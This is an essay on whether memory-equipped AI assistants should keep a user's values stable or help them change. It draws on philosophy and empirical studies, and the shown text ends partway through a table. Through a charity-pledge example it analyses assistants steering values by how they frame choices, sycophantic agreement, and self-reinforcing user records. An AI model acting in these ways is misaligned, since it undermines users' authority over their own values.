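# Should an AI assistant stabilise a person's current values or support their moral growth?

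## Two ways an assistant can treat a person's values

A personalised assistant is an AI system that keeps information about one user and uses it to adapt its answers and actions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a memory that carries over between conversations. Claude's free users have had this feature since March 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026), and ChatGPT's free users had it before then.

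Much of what an AI assistant stores about a person is minor, such as a camera model or a dislike of crowded bars. Some of it concerns her values, such as a belief that she owes something to people poorer than herself or that family comes before work. The assistant can use this record to keep her to those convictions, or to help her examine them and perhaps leave them behind. The choice is partly ethical and partly a matter of design, since developers have to decide in advance what the software will do when a user's statements no longer match what she said months earlier.

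### Values, preferences and the user model

A person's values are the things she thinks matter, which she uses to judge her own wants and choices. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as an aisle seat over a window seat or a short answer over a long one. Values last longer than preferences and can conflict with them, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't.

Developers mostly collect preferences. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) describes the usual training data as comparisons in which someone judged one output better than another for the same prompt, and treats values and beliefs as the basis of such judgements. A user may like answers that admit uncertainty because she values intellectual humility. But preferences are an unreliable guide to values. Someone who always orders the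 vegetarian dish may object to killing animals, may be following a doctor's advice about her cholesterol, or may simply like the food.

An assistant's user model is its stored or inferred picture of what the user values and prefers. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025), a philosophical paper on AI advisers that adapt to one person, describes building this model from testimony and behaviour. Testimony includes questionnaires, interviews and things the user mentions in passing, while behaviour includes searches, purchases and readings from a fitness tracker. Lang favours using both, because behavioural data need interpretation and people may be dishonest about themselves or lack self-knowledge.

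OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, the system wrote notes during a conversation after a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. From April 2025, a background process also went through past chats and wrote memories without any such instruction. The 2026 version builds on that process and gives the user a summary that she can read and correct. Other designs are harder for her to check because they keep no notes that she could read and dispute. According to Gârbacea, a developer can represent each user as a list of numbers that changes with her history, or adjust a small part of the model for her, using signals that range from explicit ratings to her edits to a draft.

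In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. In 96 per cent of cases, they detected no request to remember anything in the message that triggered the entry. About half the entries (52 per cent) contained psychological information. Of those, 73 per cent recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals, and 11 per cent recorded a belief, the category that includes a person's values. The sample was small (80 people, 65 of them with any memories), and a language model did most of the sorting, with human checks. Some values may also have been recorded as aspirations. Still, on these figures, the user model contains many of a person's wants but fairly few of the standards by which she judges them, so an assistant that tried to respect her values would often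 have to guess them from what she wants.

The assistant's guesses can then enter its record of the user. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions and assistants, found that some systems store only what the user said, while others also store what the system concluded about her. One system, GAIA, accepts only the user's own statements as evidence about her, which keeps the assistant's guesses from being recorded as facts. Without such a rule, a reply that seems to reflect knowledge of the user may be based on her words, an inference from them, or something the assistant said months ago, and she cannot tell which from reading it.

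### Two policies and what can go wrong with them

Stabilising means acting and advising so that the person keeps to the values she has already expressed. A stabilising assistant plans around the stored value, reminds her of it, and questions departures from it. OpenAI describes a mild form of this as an aim of ChatGPT's memory. Once a user has said that she is vegetarian, the system should act consistently with that. The company also wants memories to stay current, but its examples of updating are mostly dated events, such as a planned trip to Singapore that is later remembered as a past one. A conviction has no end date, so the system can't tell from the passing of time when to revise it, and the user has to tell it that her view has changed.

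Supporting growth means helping a person examine, deepen or revise her values without choosing the result for her. An assistant might ask what a promise was meant to achieve, point out that two of her commitments have started to conflict, or suggest that she talk to someone who has lived with the choice she is considering. If she keeps her original view but better understands why she holds it, that is as much growth as changing her mind would be.

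An assistant that stabilises a person's values risks entrenchment, which means it causes her values to change less than they would have through her own experience and reflection. An assistant that supports growth risks steering, which means it moves her values in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it. Both definitions compare the person with how she would have been without the assistant, which can't be observed directly. Someone who keeps the same values for ten years, or changes them after talking to a chatbot, might have done so anyway. Evidence of entrenchment or steering therefore has to come from experiments with a comparison group, or from understanding the mechanism well enough to guess what would otherwise have happened.

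Gârbacea names roughly the same two dangers, value lock-in and psychological manipulation, and argues that developers can manage them by personalising only within fixed safety constraints. This may not be enough, because a constraint on outputs works best when a single answer is harmful, and a person's values could drift or become fixed over many answers that are each reasonable.

Having an assistant adopt whatever the user said last is itself a policy on how to treat the user's values, even if a developer chooses it to stay neutral. Lang objects that complete deference to the latest statement risks indulging weakness of will and "evaluative caprice", since a remark made late at night in a bad week would overwrite a view the person had held for years. Deference also passes on the assistant's own influence if earlier conversations with it shaped the latest statement.

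### Where the question comes from

Philosophers first considered a narrower version of this question, about software that gives moral advice. In 2018, Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an artificial moral advisor that would take moral criteria from its user and work out what they implied for a particular choice. They recognised that the advice might lead users to revise those criteria. For example, a utilitarian who finds the advice far too demanding might conclude that she is a less strict utilitarian than she had thought. In 2020, Lara and Deckers described a Socratic alternative, which aims to improve the user's moral deliberation without supplying a doctrine.

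By 2023, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions and values, had framed the question more generally. AI systems can go wrong by illegitimately changing people's values or by preventing legitimate changes. This framing covers recommender systems and whole societies as well as one person and her assistant.

The following year, Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) applied the question to assistants, which it expected to influence "who we want to be and to become". Its chapter on relationships between users and assistants asks whether an assistant should follow the preferences it infers, which may just reinforce what the user already believes and wants, or serve her long-term interests and well-being, which would sometimes mean challenging her. Gabriel and colleagues left this open for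 designers and added that not every user need want an assistant for self-improvement. These two options don't quite match stabilising values and supporting growth. Other people can claim to know a person's long-term interests better than she does, and an assistant that pressed those interests on her until she shared them would be steering her, however kindly. Gabriel and colleagues recognised this risk and warned in the same chapter against assistants that make paternalistic decisions at odds with the user's own conception of her good.

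Lang's 2025 paper discusses assistants that keep a model of one person over time, and it covers anything a person might aspire to, not only morality. Lang uses the term "Anchoring Problem" for the question of whether such an assistant should "drop anchor" at the values the user started with or "chase the horizon" of whatever she aspires to now.

### A pledge in January, a cancellation in September

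In a hypothetical case, a woman asks her assistant in January to hold her to giving away a tenth of her income. The assistant sets up monthly transfers to charity and stores a note about the pledge. In September she tells it to cancel the transfers and says she no longer sees giving as a duty.

She may stop her own payments, but what she now values is uncertain, and so is what the assistant should say to her and write in its record. Her January request complicates this, because people ask to be held to something when they expect to waver. If the assistant treats her decision in September as final, it ignores the one instruction she gave for that situation.

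Her words fit the kind of lapse philosophers call akrasia, in which a person acts against their better judgement without having changed it. The rent has gone up and she would like a holiday, but when she is honest with herself, she still believes she ought to give. Denying that duty is more comfortable for her than admitting she has fallen short of it.

They fit a real change of mind just as well. Suppose she spent the summer nursing her father and came to think that her first duty is to the people near her. She has thought about it, can explain it, and feels no guilt about the transfers.

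The record may also have been wrong from the beginning. In January she had made a New Year's resolution with a friend, to see how it felt, and the assistant wrote down that she regards giving as a moral duty. Her "no longer" seems to count against this explanation, but after eight months of reminders phrased in terms of duty, she may have taken the phrase for her own. Dash and colleagues cite a user who asked for bands like Nirvana and whose stored memory then read "User likes Nirvana", though they judged most entries faithful and found that about 9 per cent had weak support or none in what the user had said. Passing remarks seem especially prone to this kind of error. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models that write their own memories, giving each an ordinary chat about something like a dinner menu, with or without one passing remark. With the remark, between 78 and 100 per cent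 of the resulting notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms; without it, at most 5 per cent did. The stored trait had a clear effect on later answers in only one of the five models. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found something similar in the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where temporary symptoms were stored as permanent diagnoses. A passing enthusiasm seems open to the same error.

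The remaining possibility is that the assistant changed her view. Since spring she has asked it for help with her budget, and each time it has put the transfers at the top of a list headed "optional spending". Nobody argued with her about duty, but she got used to that description and by September she agreed with it. Lang raises a related worry, that users may defer to what the machine tells them about themselves and so make it true.

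These explanations call for different responses, so a blanket rule works badly. If September is a lapse, an assistant that reminds her of January is doing what she asked, and one that follows her latest words lets her down. If she has changed her mind, the same reminders push her to keep her old values. If the record was mistaken, they hold her to a value she never had. If the assistant's budgeting advice weakened her conviction, an assistant that promptly obeys her in September finishes steering her away from it. More than one explanation can also be true, since the rent went up, the word "optional" was on the list, and she did do some thinking over the summer.

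Entrenchment and steering can occur together. Suppose the pledge had continued past September. Every month the assistant reminds her of the tenth she pledged and, when she asks where to send it, ranks charities by lives saved per pound. After a year, her belief that she ought to give is as firm as it was in January, and firmer than her own experience would have left it. But her loyalty to the local hospice that looked after her mother, which was why she started giving, has faded.

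## Arguments for keeping current values and for helping them develop

Philosophers have written about most parts of the problem that the woman's pledge raises, usually when discussing promises, careers and children. Their arguments support both stabilising a person's values and helping them develop.

### The case for keeping current values

The argument for stabilising has three premises:

1. People have authority over their own values.
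2. Only the values a person holds now, and has thought about, carry that authority.
3. An assistant that works to change those values puts its judgement in place of hers.

If all three hold, the assistant should treat her present considered values as settled and help her act on them.

Authority here means the right to decide, and people can have it even when they are wrong. Someone's values may be trivial or cruel, and holding them doesn't make them good, but other people don't gain the right to decide for that person. If a patient refuses an operation for a bad reason, the surgeon still may not operate.

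The worry that a person's values may not really be hers is harder to answer. Someone whose parents taught her that she deserves little has a value that other people put there, and so does someone who has read the word "optional" above her charity payments for six months. But nearly everyone's values come from parents, teachers and friends, so an outside origin can't disqualify a value by itself. Defenders of stabilising therefore say that authority belongs to a person's "considered" values, the ones she would keep after examining them and their origins. Most people have never examined most of their values, so an assistant that respected only considered ones would have to encourage some examination, which is what supporters of moral growth recommend.

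Counting only a person's present values seems odd at first, because people regularly rely on their past decisions. A resolution would be pointless if it stopped mattering whenever someone no longer felt like keeping it. The future self has a claim too, since she has to live with what the present one does. The usual reply is that past and future matter because the present person cares about them. She keeps her word because she now cares about keeping it, and she pays into a pension because she now cares about her old age. There is little theory on this point. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) remarks that philosophers have discussed changing values at length as a problem for rational choice but hardly at all as a problem for autonomy.

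An assistant that gives reasons need not be substituting its judgement for the user's. People change one another's values by argument, and a friend who points out that you have neglected your brother hasn't taken over your judgement. An assistant differs from a friend because it selects which considerations to raise over months or years, and one system may be doing this for millions of people. But this counts against stabilising as well, since an assistant that reminds the woman of her pledge every month and never mentions the hospice is also selecting what to raise. The premise about substituted judgement is more defensible if it covers only assistants that aim at a particular result. Lang wants a personalised adviser to offer reasons that already matter to the user, and not to persuade her to care about things that leave her indifferent. That would permit much help with growth while excluding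 the more obvious kinds of steering.

### Parfit's Russian and advance commitments

The emphasis on present values causes trouble when someone wants to protect them from her future self. In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

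The argument for stabilising a person's values favours the young man on the day he signs, but not in middle age. By then he holds a landowner's values and has thought about them, so the same argument favours giving him what he asks. If only present considered values have authority, his socialist ideals lost theirs when he gave them up. The argument therefore can't justify holding a person to values she has sincerely abandoned. It can only give an assistant a reason not to bring the change about.

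The wife's refusal needs another defence, and Parfit considers two. One is clouded judgement. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs, the friend may refuse him later because addiction clouds his judgement. Odysseus's crew may likewise refuse to untie him from the mast because he is under a spell. Neither case requires a theory about changing selves. The Russian, however, is neither addicted nor under a spell, and Parfit observes that most of us think a person whose judgement is not clouded can always release us from a promise we made to him.

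The other ground is that the man who asks is not quite the man to whom she made the promise. On what Parfit calls the Simple View, being the same person is a deep fact that holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, which he defended at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), it consists in memories, intentions and character traits that link one part of a life to another, and these links come in degrees. We could then describe a long life as a series of selves, as historians describe Anglo-Saxon and medieval England as successive nations. The wife may believe that the young man she married no longer exists, and that nobody is left who could release her from the promise. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes this belief more plausible.

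Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepted Parfit's view of promises for the sake of argument and found that it undermines the wife's position. On that view, a self can bind only itself. But the young man's document gives away land that his later self will inherit, so he is trying to bind someone else. If twenty years have made the husband a different self, they have presumably also weakened the wife's connection to the woman who promised. The husband still has many of his memories, traits and projects, and she made her promise to him, "not only to the socialist aspect of him", so he keeps some right to release her. Beck leaves open whether that partial right cancels her partial obligation.

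His point about the wife's own ageing doesn't apply to an assistant's memory, where a note from January can read the same in twenty years. This makes the assistant a stricter guardian than the wife, but a less informed one. She knew the young man and could ask herself what he would have thought of his older self's reasons, while the assistant may have little more than a sentence and a date to go on.

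When people change their minds about an advance commitment, ethics and law mostly give priority to the later self. Lang points out that people may rewrite their wills and advance directives, divorce, and withdraw consent, and he takes this as a sign of how widely we accept that values really change. Advance directives, which set out the medical treatment a patient wants if she can no longer decide, fit this pattern because they apply only once she has lost the ability to decide. Until then, she can revoke them.

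The book chapter *How should we treat our future selves?* turns this practice into a moral theory. Under this theory, a person ought not to make choices that jeopardise her future ability to act on principles of any kind. She is also responsible for the foreseeable effects of her choices on her future self, who has a "right to an open present", meaning a claim to live by the principles she holds at that time. The Russian's scheme seems to violate that right, but the smoker's pact probably doesn't, because addiction itself threatens his ability to act on his principles.

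This suggests a limit on what the woman with the pledge could authorise in January. She could ask the assistant to remind her of her reasons, make her wait a week, or ask what has changed, but she couldn't give it a standing right to refuse her. If she has come to a new conviction, the assistant can reasonably question her about it because of her January request, but that request is a poor reason to resist her answer.

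### The case for helping values develop

The argument for growth also has three premises:

1. People have often been wrong about what matters.
2. Many people want to become better than they are.
3. Some experiences change a person's values in ways that nobody can assess beforehand.

An assistant that held people to their current values would preserve some of their mistakes, hinder the many who want their values to change, and steer people away from experiences whose worth they could see only afterwards.

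John Stuart Mill made the classic argument from fallibility in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that he can't be mistaken, yet people in every age have held opinions that later generations thought false or absurd. Mill believed that people can correct their errors through experience and discussion, and that they need discussion to interpret experience. He was defending free speech, but the reasoning extends to a person's plan of life. Someone who now thinks some of her values at twenty were mistaken has evidence that some of her present values are mistaken too, though she can't yet tell which.

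However, past mistakes in people's values don't show how those values should change. People can replace a mistaken value with a worse one, and an assistant's developers are as fallible as its users. If one system nudged millions of people towards the same change, it would also reduce the variety of ways of living that Mill thought people learn from. His argument can survive these problems because it requires that people hear contrary opinions and remain free to act on what they learn, not that anyone already know the right answer. It therefore gives an assistant a good reason not to shield a user from objections to her values, but a much weaker reason to argue for a particular change.

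Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about the wish to become better. Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. She doesn't fully value it yet, so she can't give the reasons an experienced listener could give, but she has a partial grasp of something good and acts in order to grasp it better. Callard contrasts this with ambition, where someone pursues a goal whose value she already understands. thiagovscoelho (2023), in a blogger's notes on the theory, concludes that people are responsible for their own development, because they have to do the work of appreciating the new value themselves. On that account, an assistant can accompany the student in this work but can't do it for her.

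A defender of stabilising could reply that the wish to love music is one of the student's present values, and that the assistant can serve it as it would serve a wish to run a marathon. This is right up to a point, but the student's idea of her goal will change as she approaches it, whereas a runner already knows what finishing a marathon means. Lang proposes an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wishes to be, and chooses the reply most likely to narrow the gap. The second model may be incomplete, romanticised or contradictory, and a value can appeal less once the user knows it better. If the student discovers after a year that she loves folk singing, an adviser still using the old model will keep sending her to the opera. Lang therefore makes both models revisable, which means the adviser no longer just keeps her to values she has expressed.

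Many people have no such ambitions for themselves, or have them only about their fitness. The premise supports offering help to those who do have them, without pressing it on the rest.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns changes that a person can't preview. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches her what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Having a first child is often both. Before the birth, she doesn't know what being a parent will be like for her, and she will later judge it with a parent's values, so she can't just imagine the two futures and pick the one she prefers. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero's *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses Paul's work in its case against freezing preferences, because an assistant that anchors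 someone to her current values may keep her from the experiences through which values often change.

She could ask parents or read surveys of how satisfied they are, and Paul doesn't deny that such evidence exists. But parents judge by the values parenthood gave them and childless people judge by their own, so neither group can tell her how the choice looks by a standard she shares with both. More awkwardly for the growth case, if nobody can assess the experience beforehand, the assistant can't either, so it has no basis for recommending parenthood or warning her against it. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become, and an assistant can raise that question without knowing the answer.

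### Do people foresee how their values will change?

If people could predict how their values would develop, much of this dispute would be easier to settle in practice. The Russian, for example, could have set an expiry date. The best-known evidence that people predict badly comes from a series of studies in *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). Most of the more than 19,000 participants came through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four in five were women.

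In a study of values by Quoidbach and colleagues, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. They were then randomly assigned to rate the values again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life, for example what 30-year-olds expected and what 40-year-olds remembered. People looking ahead predicted less change than people looking back reported. The difference shrank with age but was still clear among the oldest participants (the standardised regression coefficient was −0.46 overall and −0.34 from age 50 up). Separate studies of personality and of preferences, such as favourite food and best friend, gave similar results.

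In a final study, Quoidbach and colleagues tested whether the mistake costs people money. They asked some of 170 people how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and the average answer was $129. They asked the rest how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago play in the coming week, and the average was $80.

Soon after publication, Jarrett (2013) objected to the comparison with memories in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, since the people looking ahead may have been right and the people looking back may have exaggerated. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check this with a survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On an index where higher numbers mean less change, the Americans' actual change was 0.52, while remembered change in the French sample was 0.51 and predicted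 change was 0.65. This suggests that people predicted too little change. But the two samples had answered different questionnaires, and the check covered only personality. Jarrett also thought the concert comparison was unfair, since people know how their old favourites turned out and can still hope for the best from their new ones.

Another objection is that a person may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If her interest in security is as likely to rise as to fall, her best guess is that her rating will stay the same. Berreby, a science writer, reports a version of this objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who says that someone can expect to change a lot, yet predict no change in each particular taste, without making an error. Quoidbach and colleagues had asked 1,163 further participants how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and found the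 same gap between reported past change and predicted future change. This partly answers the objection, but they didn't ask the equivalent question about values.

Later researchers followed the same people over time. In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) asked 155 American college students to rate their values and personality and to predict their ratings a year later, then measured them again. They did the same over four months with 203 students about to graduate. Participants underestimated how much they would change (an average effect of 0.72 standard deviations across all the measures, which is fairly large) and afterwards underestimated how much they had changed (0.51). The second result goes against the suspicion that people exaggerate their past changes.

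Some of the gap may still be noise. People who answer a questionnaire twice give slightly different answers, and these differences count as change. Predictions made minutes after the first answers include little of this variation. A ten-item personality scale was the only measure that didn't fit the general pattern, and people answered it more consistently on retest than the five-item version, which did fit. The participants were also in their early twenties, and four months or a year is a short time for values to change.

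Researchers disagree about whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change, partly because they measure the error differently. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 American adults and found that 36 per cent had predicted too little change over about a decade, 38 per cent had been accurate and 26 per cent had predicted too much. They concluded that the illusion didn't apply to most people. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found that the average change was larger than people had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*. They found the same gap (0.97 points against a predicted 0.82 on an eleven-point scale) but pointed out that this comparison ignores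 whether satisfaction rose or fell. When they took direction into account, they found that people in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected too much improvement. These findings are compatible, because a minority who are far off can raise an average, but they concern life satisfaction rather than values.

The gap may also be partly cultural. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less in future than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered.

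Young Americans, then, seem to underestimate how much their values will change, though the evidence for older people over a decade relies on memory. Underestimating change gives some support to the case for growth, since people who expect to stay the same may commit themselves too firmly, much as they offered too much for the concert. But Molouki and colleagues found that people whose ratings had fallen, which independent raters generally regarded as a change for the worse, had made larger errors in predicting their values than people whose ratings had risen. If the changes people fail to foresee are mostly unwelcome, they have a reason to want some protection against them.

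### Improvement by whose standard?

The main objection to supporting moral growth is that an assistant can't know whether it is helping a person's values to grow unless it can tell improvement from mere change. Each of the obvious standards for telling them apart has a problem.

The developer could supply the standard, but then the assistant would be shaping people to the developer's taste. The standard could be the moral truth, but someone would have to say what that is, and people disagree. Using the person's current values would be less intrusive. By that standard, correcting inconsistencies and finding better means to her ends can count as improvements, but learning to care about something new can't. The woman who spent her summer nursing her father would have to count her new sense of duty to her family as an error, because the values she held in January ranked it lower.

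A person's later approval is an unreliable test of whether a change in their values was good, because successful indoctrination also produces approval. A recruit whom a sect has fully converted is grateful for the conversion, and a more thorough conversion produces more gratitude. The test does rely on the person's own standard and leave room for learning, and people often use it, as when a pianist says she is glad her parents made her practise.

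L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this problem in 2019 about nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice that leave every option open. According to Pettigrew, who takes up their argument in *Nudging for Changing Selves*, they were criticising a test that asks whether the person nudged judges the nudge to be legitimate. If the nudge led to an experience that changed her values, she may approve of it afterwards only because of that change. For example, if an assistant nudges a couple who are unsure about having children towards parenthood, they may become devoted parents and thank it. If it had nudged them the other way, they might have been happy without children and thanked it too. Both nudges could pass the test, so passing it doesn't show which nudge was right, or whether either was.

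This does not favour stabilising, because someone whose assistant has kept her to the same convictions for twenty years will probably approve of that too. But if a person objects to a process even after it has had every chance to shape her views in its favour, her objection is strong evidence against it.

The difference between Callard's music student and the sect's recruit seems to be how their values changed, for instance whether they could hear the other side and could have stopped. Requiring approval beforehand as well as afterwards wouldn't clearly separate them. Although the student chose her music class and the recruit didn't choose to become a zealot, many recruits do begin voluntarily, looking for a purpose in life, and the student can't endorse in advance a love of music that she doesn't yet have. Even a formal test of influence that uses later endorsement would need some condition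 on how the change came about.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Another response is to accept that no single self's opinion settles the matter. Richard Pettigrew wrote a book on this after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He could judge the choice by his current values, which might favour staying childless, or by the values he would have as a parent. He proposed treating himself as something like a corporate body made up of selves with different values.

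Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* gives a rule that differs from ordinary decision theory in one way. The person still uses her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is, but she rates how good each outcome would be by taking a weighted average of the scores that her past, present and future selves would give it.

The pledge is a simple example if we leave out the uncertainty. Suppose each of the woman's selves scores each option out of ten. The January self has a weight of 0.2, the September self 0.5 and the future self 0.3. All these numbers are invented.

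| | Past self (weight 0.2) | Present self (weight 0.5) | Future self (weight 0.3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pledge | 10 | 3 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Drop the pledge | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |

Keeping the pledge scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.1, and dropping it scores 0.4 + 4.0 + 1.2, so the two options tie at 5.6. If 0.1 of the weight moves from the future self to the present one, dropping the pledge scores higher, by 6.0 to 5.2. If 0.1 moves the other way, keeping it scores higher by the same margin. The facts about the woman are the same in all three calculations, and none of the weightings looks unreasonable.

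The method usefully makes explicit the weights that other policies leave hidden. An assistant that always follows the latest message gives all the weight to the present self, and one that guards the January note gives it all to past selves. The method also reduces the problem of later approval. In the pledge example, the future self's gratitude has a weight of only 0.3, and the selves who existed before the influence have the rest. Pettigrew draws on the method for an alternative test of nudges.

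Weighting the scores of current and future selves doesn't remove the problem, however, because the future self's scores depend on what happens to her. Suppose the assistant spends two years presenting charity as an extravagance, until the future self gives keeping the pledge a 3 and dropping it a 9. With the original weights, dropping it then wins by 7.1 to 4.4 because of the assistant's steering. Preventing this would require giving less weight to future selves whose values came about in the wrong way, which requires a separate account of what the wrong way is. Scores given at different times are also hard to compare, since a 10 given just after a New Year's resolution may not express more concern than an 8 given in September.

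Then someone has to set the weights. If the woman sets them in September, she can give her present self another tenth and get the result she already wanted. If her January self could set them, she would be binding someone who no longer agrees with her, like the young Russian. A developer could choose a default, but it would decide close cases for everyone who never changed it, and few users would know it existed. Parfit's work suggests a less arbitrary rule, which gives more weight to selves more closely connected to the person now choosing by memory, intention and character. That rule would give little weight to the selves that follow a great change, such as the parent or the convert, so it would tend to favour the values she already has. Someone would also have to measure the connections.

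The woman herself seems to have the best claim to choose the weights, ideally while she doesn't know which option they will favour. But this again relies on her authority, which is where the case for stabilising began. The case for growth relies on it too. Supporters of growth object to indoctrination, and to an assistant that hides contrary reasons, because both take a decision away from her.

Defenders of the two positions disagree about what her authority covers. Those who favour stabilising her values think it covers the conclusion she has reached, so the assistant should leave that conclusion alone until she changes it herself. Those who favour growth think it covers her ability to reach conclusions, which she can partly lose even while her stated values stay the same. Both would have the assistant argue against her pledge if she asked, but they disagree about what it should do if she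 doesn't. Suppose she had said nothing in September and had kept paying each month with a little less conviction. An assistant that stabilises values would have kept making the transfers, while one that supports growth would have asked whether she still meant the pledge.

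## How personalisation can fix a person's values in place

If the woman says nothing in September and her conviction slowly weakens, her assistant may help keep her values where they are, even if no one decided that it should. It could do this by basing its advice on an old record of her, acting for her the way she used to act, agreeing with whatever she says, or taking the place of people who would have disagreed with her.

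### Old records and repeated choices

Suppose she gets a bonus at work and asks the assistant what to do with it. The assistant finds its January note that she regards giving as a duty, so it lists two charities above a holiday and an Italian course. She picks a charity, partly because it came first, and the assistant counts her choice as new evidence for the note, even though the note influenced that choice. Tomašev and colleagues point to research that found the same circularity in recommender systems, which learned from choices that their own suggestions had shaped and so amplified the preferences they had started with.

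This can happen even if the note was accurate in January. The assistant knows about her only from the information it receives, and she may never have mentioned the summer she spent nursing her father.

An assistant that acts for her can preserve an old value with even less involvement from her. If she made the monthly payment herself, she would have twelve chances a year to notice that she was reluctant, and she loses these when the assistant pays. A bank's standing order has the same effect, but only for a single payment. An assistant may apply the pledge to decisions she never connected with it, such as which hotel to book or whether to accept an invitation to an expensive dinner. These actions also change her circumstances. Charities write to thank her, friends stop inviting her to expensive dinners, and after a year she would have to undo many arrangements to live differently.

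People often delegate a decision so that they don't have to think about it again, and few of us would want to reconsider our pension contributions every month. Losing these chances to reconsider matters only if the person would have used some of them to change their mind, which is hard for anyone else to tell.

### Agreement and the loss of friction

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users and validate them, whether or not their views have merit. When an assistant agrees with a person, she gets no new argument for her view, but she also doesn't face the hesitation or awkward question that might have made her reconsider it. If she complains that her brother is selfish for not helping with their father, a friend might ask how things are going for her brother at work, while a sycophantic assistant would sympathise with her and offer to draft a message to him.

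Old records and sycophancy can influence a person in opposite directions. Suppose a woman makes a pledge in January and cancels it in September. An assistant relying on its January record would treat her as still holding her earlier view, while a sycophantic assistant would have praised both decisions. Sycophancy therefore doesn't necessarily keep her values the same for long. It makes her current view more comfortable to keep, so it should have the most effect on views that other people would have challenged.

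Other people challenge a user less if she spends less time with them. A passage from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which appears in PromptRiskDB's *Limiting users' opportunities for personal development and growth*, describes users who want a companion without the hurdles of dealing with someone who has opinions, preferences and flaws of their own. Assistants optimised for engagement are likely to encourage such "frictionless" relationships. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) also names lost opportunities for personal development as a risk. It distinguishes a relationship's benefits, which may be small and immediate, from its contribution to flourishing, meaning a person's growth into the kind of person she wants to be. On this distinction, a companion could benefit a user in every conversation without making her more patient or honest, even after five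 years.

According to the newsletter Relational AI, a commentary in *Science* argues that children learn moral reasoning through disagreement, not compliance, and that moral and social development depends on social friction.

The argument depends on the assistant replacing human company. Someone who talks to an assistant on the train and then has dinner with her sister loses little of the friction that comes from dealing with other people. Friction can also hold values in place, as when a family mocks a teenager for giving up meat. For someone whose neighbours all think alike, an assistant may be the first to present an opposing view. The argument may also apply less to adults than to children, because adults already have some practice in moral reasoning.

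Gârbacea, who favours personalisation, says one of its benefits is less friction, because users no longer have to keep explaining what they want. She also warns that a system which satisfies current preferences too well may remove the challenges that lead people to refine them, and make people so comfortable with their present values that they never consider alternatives. Repeated explanations and challenges are different kinds of friction, but they overlap, because having to explain again what you want, though tedious, is also a chance to notice that you no longer want it.

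### A mathematical model of the lag

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a mathematical model of what happens when everyone has an assistant that keeps a record of their values. The model represents a person's values as a point in a space where each dimension stands for one value and runs from −1 to 1. V is the user's current values, and M is the assistant's record of them. E, the environment, is the values that would serve the user best in the society around them. E moves as society changes, for example when a population ages or a farming economy industrialises.

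In the simplest version, with one user and one assistant, these points move as follows:

- V moves towards M with strength α and towards E with strength w, so its rate of change is α(M − V) + w(E − V).
- M moves towards V at rate λ, so its rate of change is λ(V − M).

The parameter α is how strongly the assistant's behaviour pulls the user back towards its record of her, although Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength". The strength w is how readily she learns from the world, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record.

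Now let the environment move in one direction at a constant speed v. After a while the user and the record move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The record moves at λ times its distance from the user, so to keep up it must trail her by v/λ. It therefore pulls her back with a force of αv/λ. The environment pulls her forward with a force of w times her lag, and the difference between these forces must equal v, or she would not be keeping pace. This gives

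w × lag = v + αv/λ, so lag = v × (α + λ)/(λw).

The table shows the result for a drift of 0.002 per step and w = 0.05. These are the default settings in the simulations, along with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1.

| α | λ | User's distance behind the environment | Record's distance behind the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
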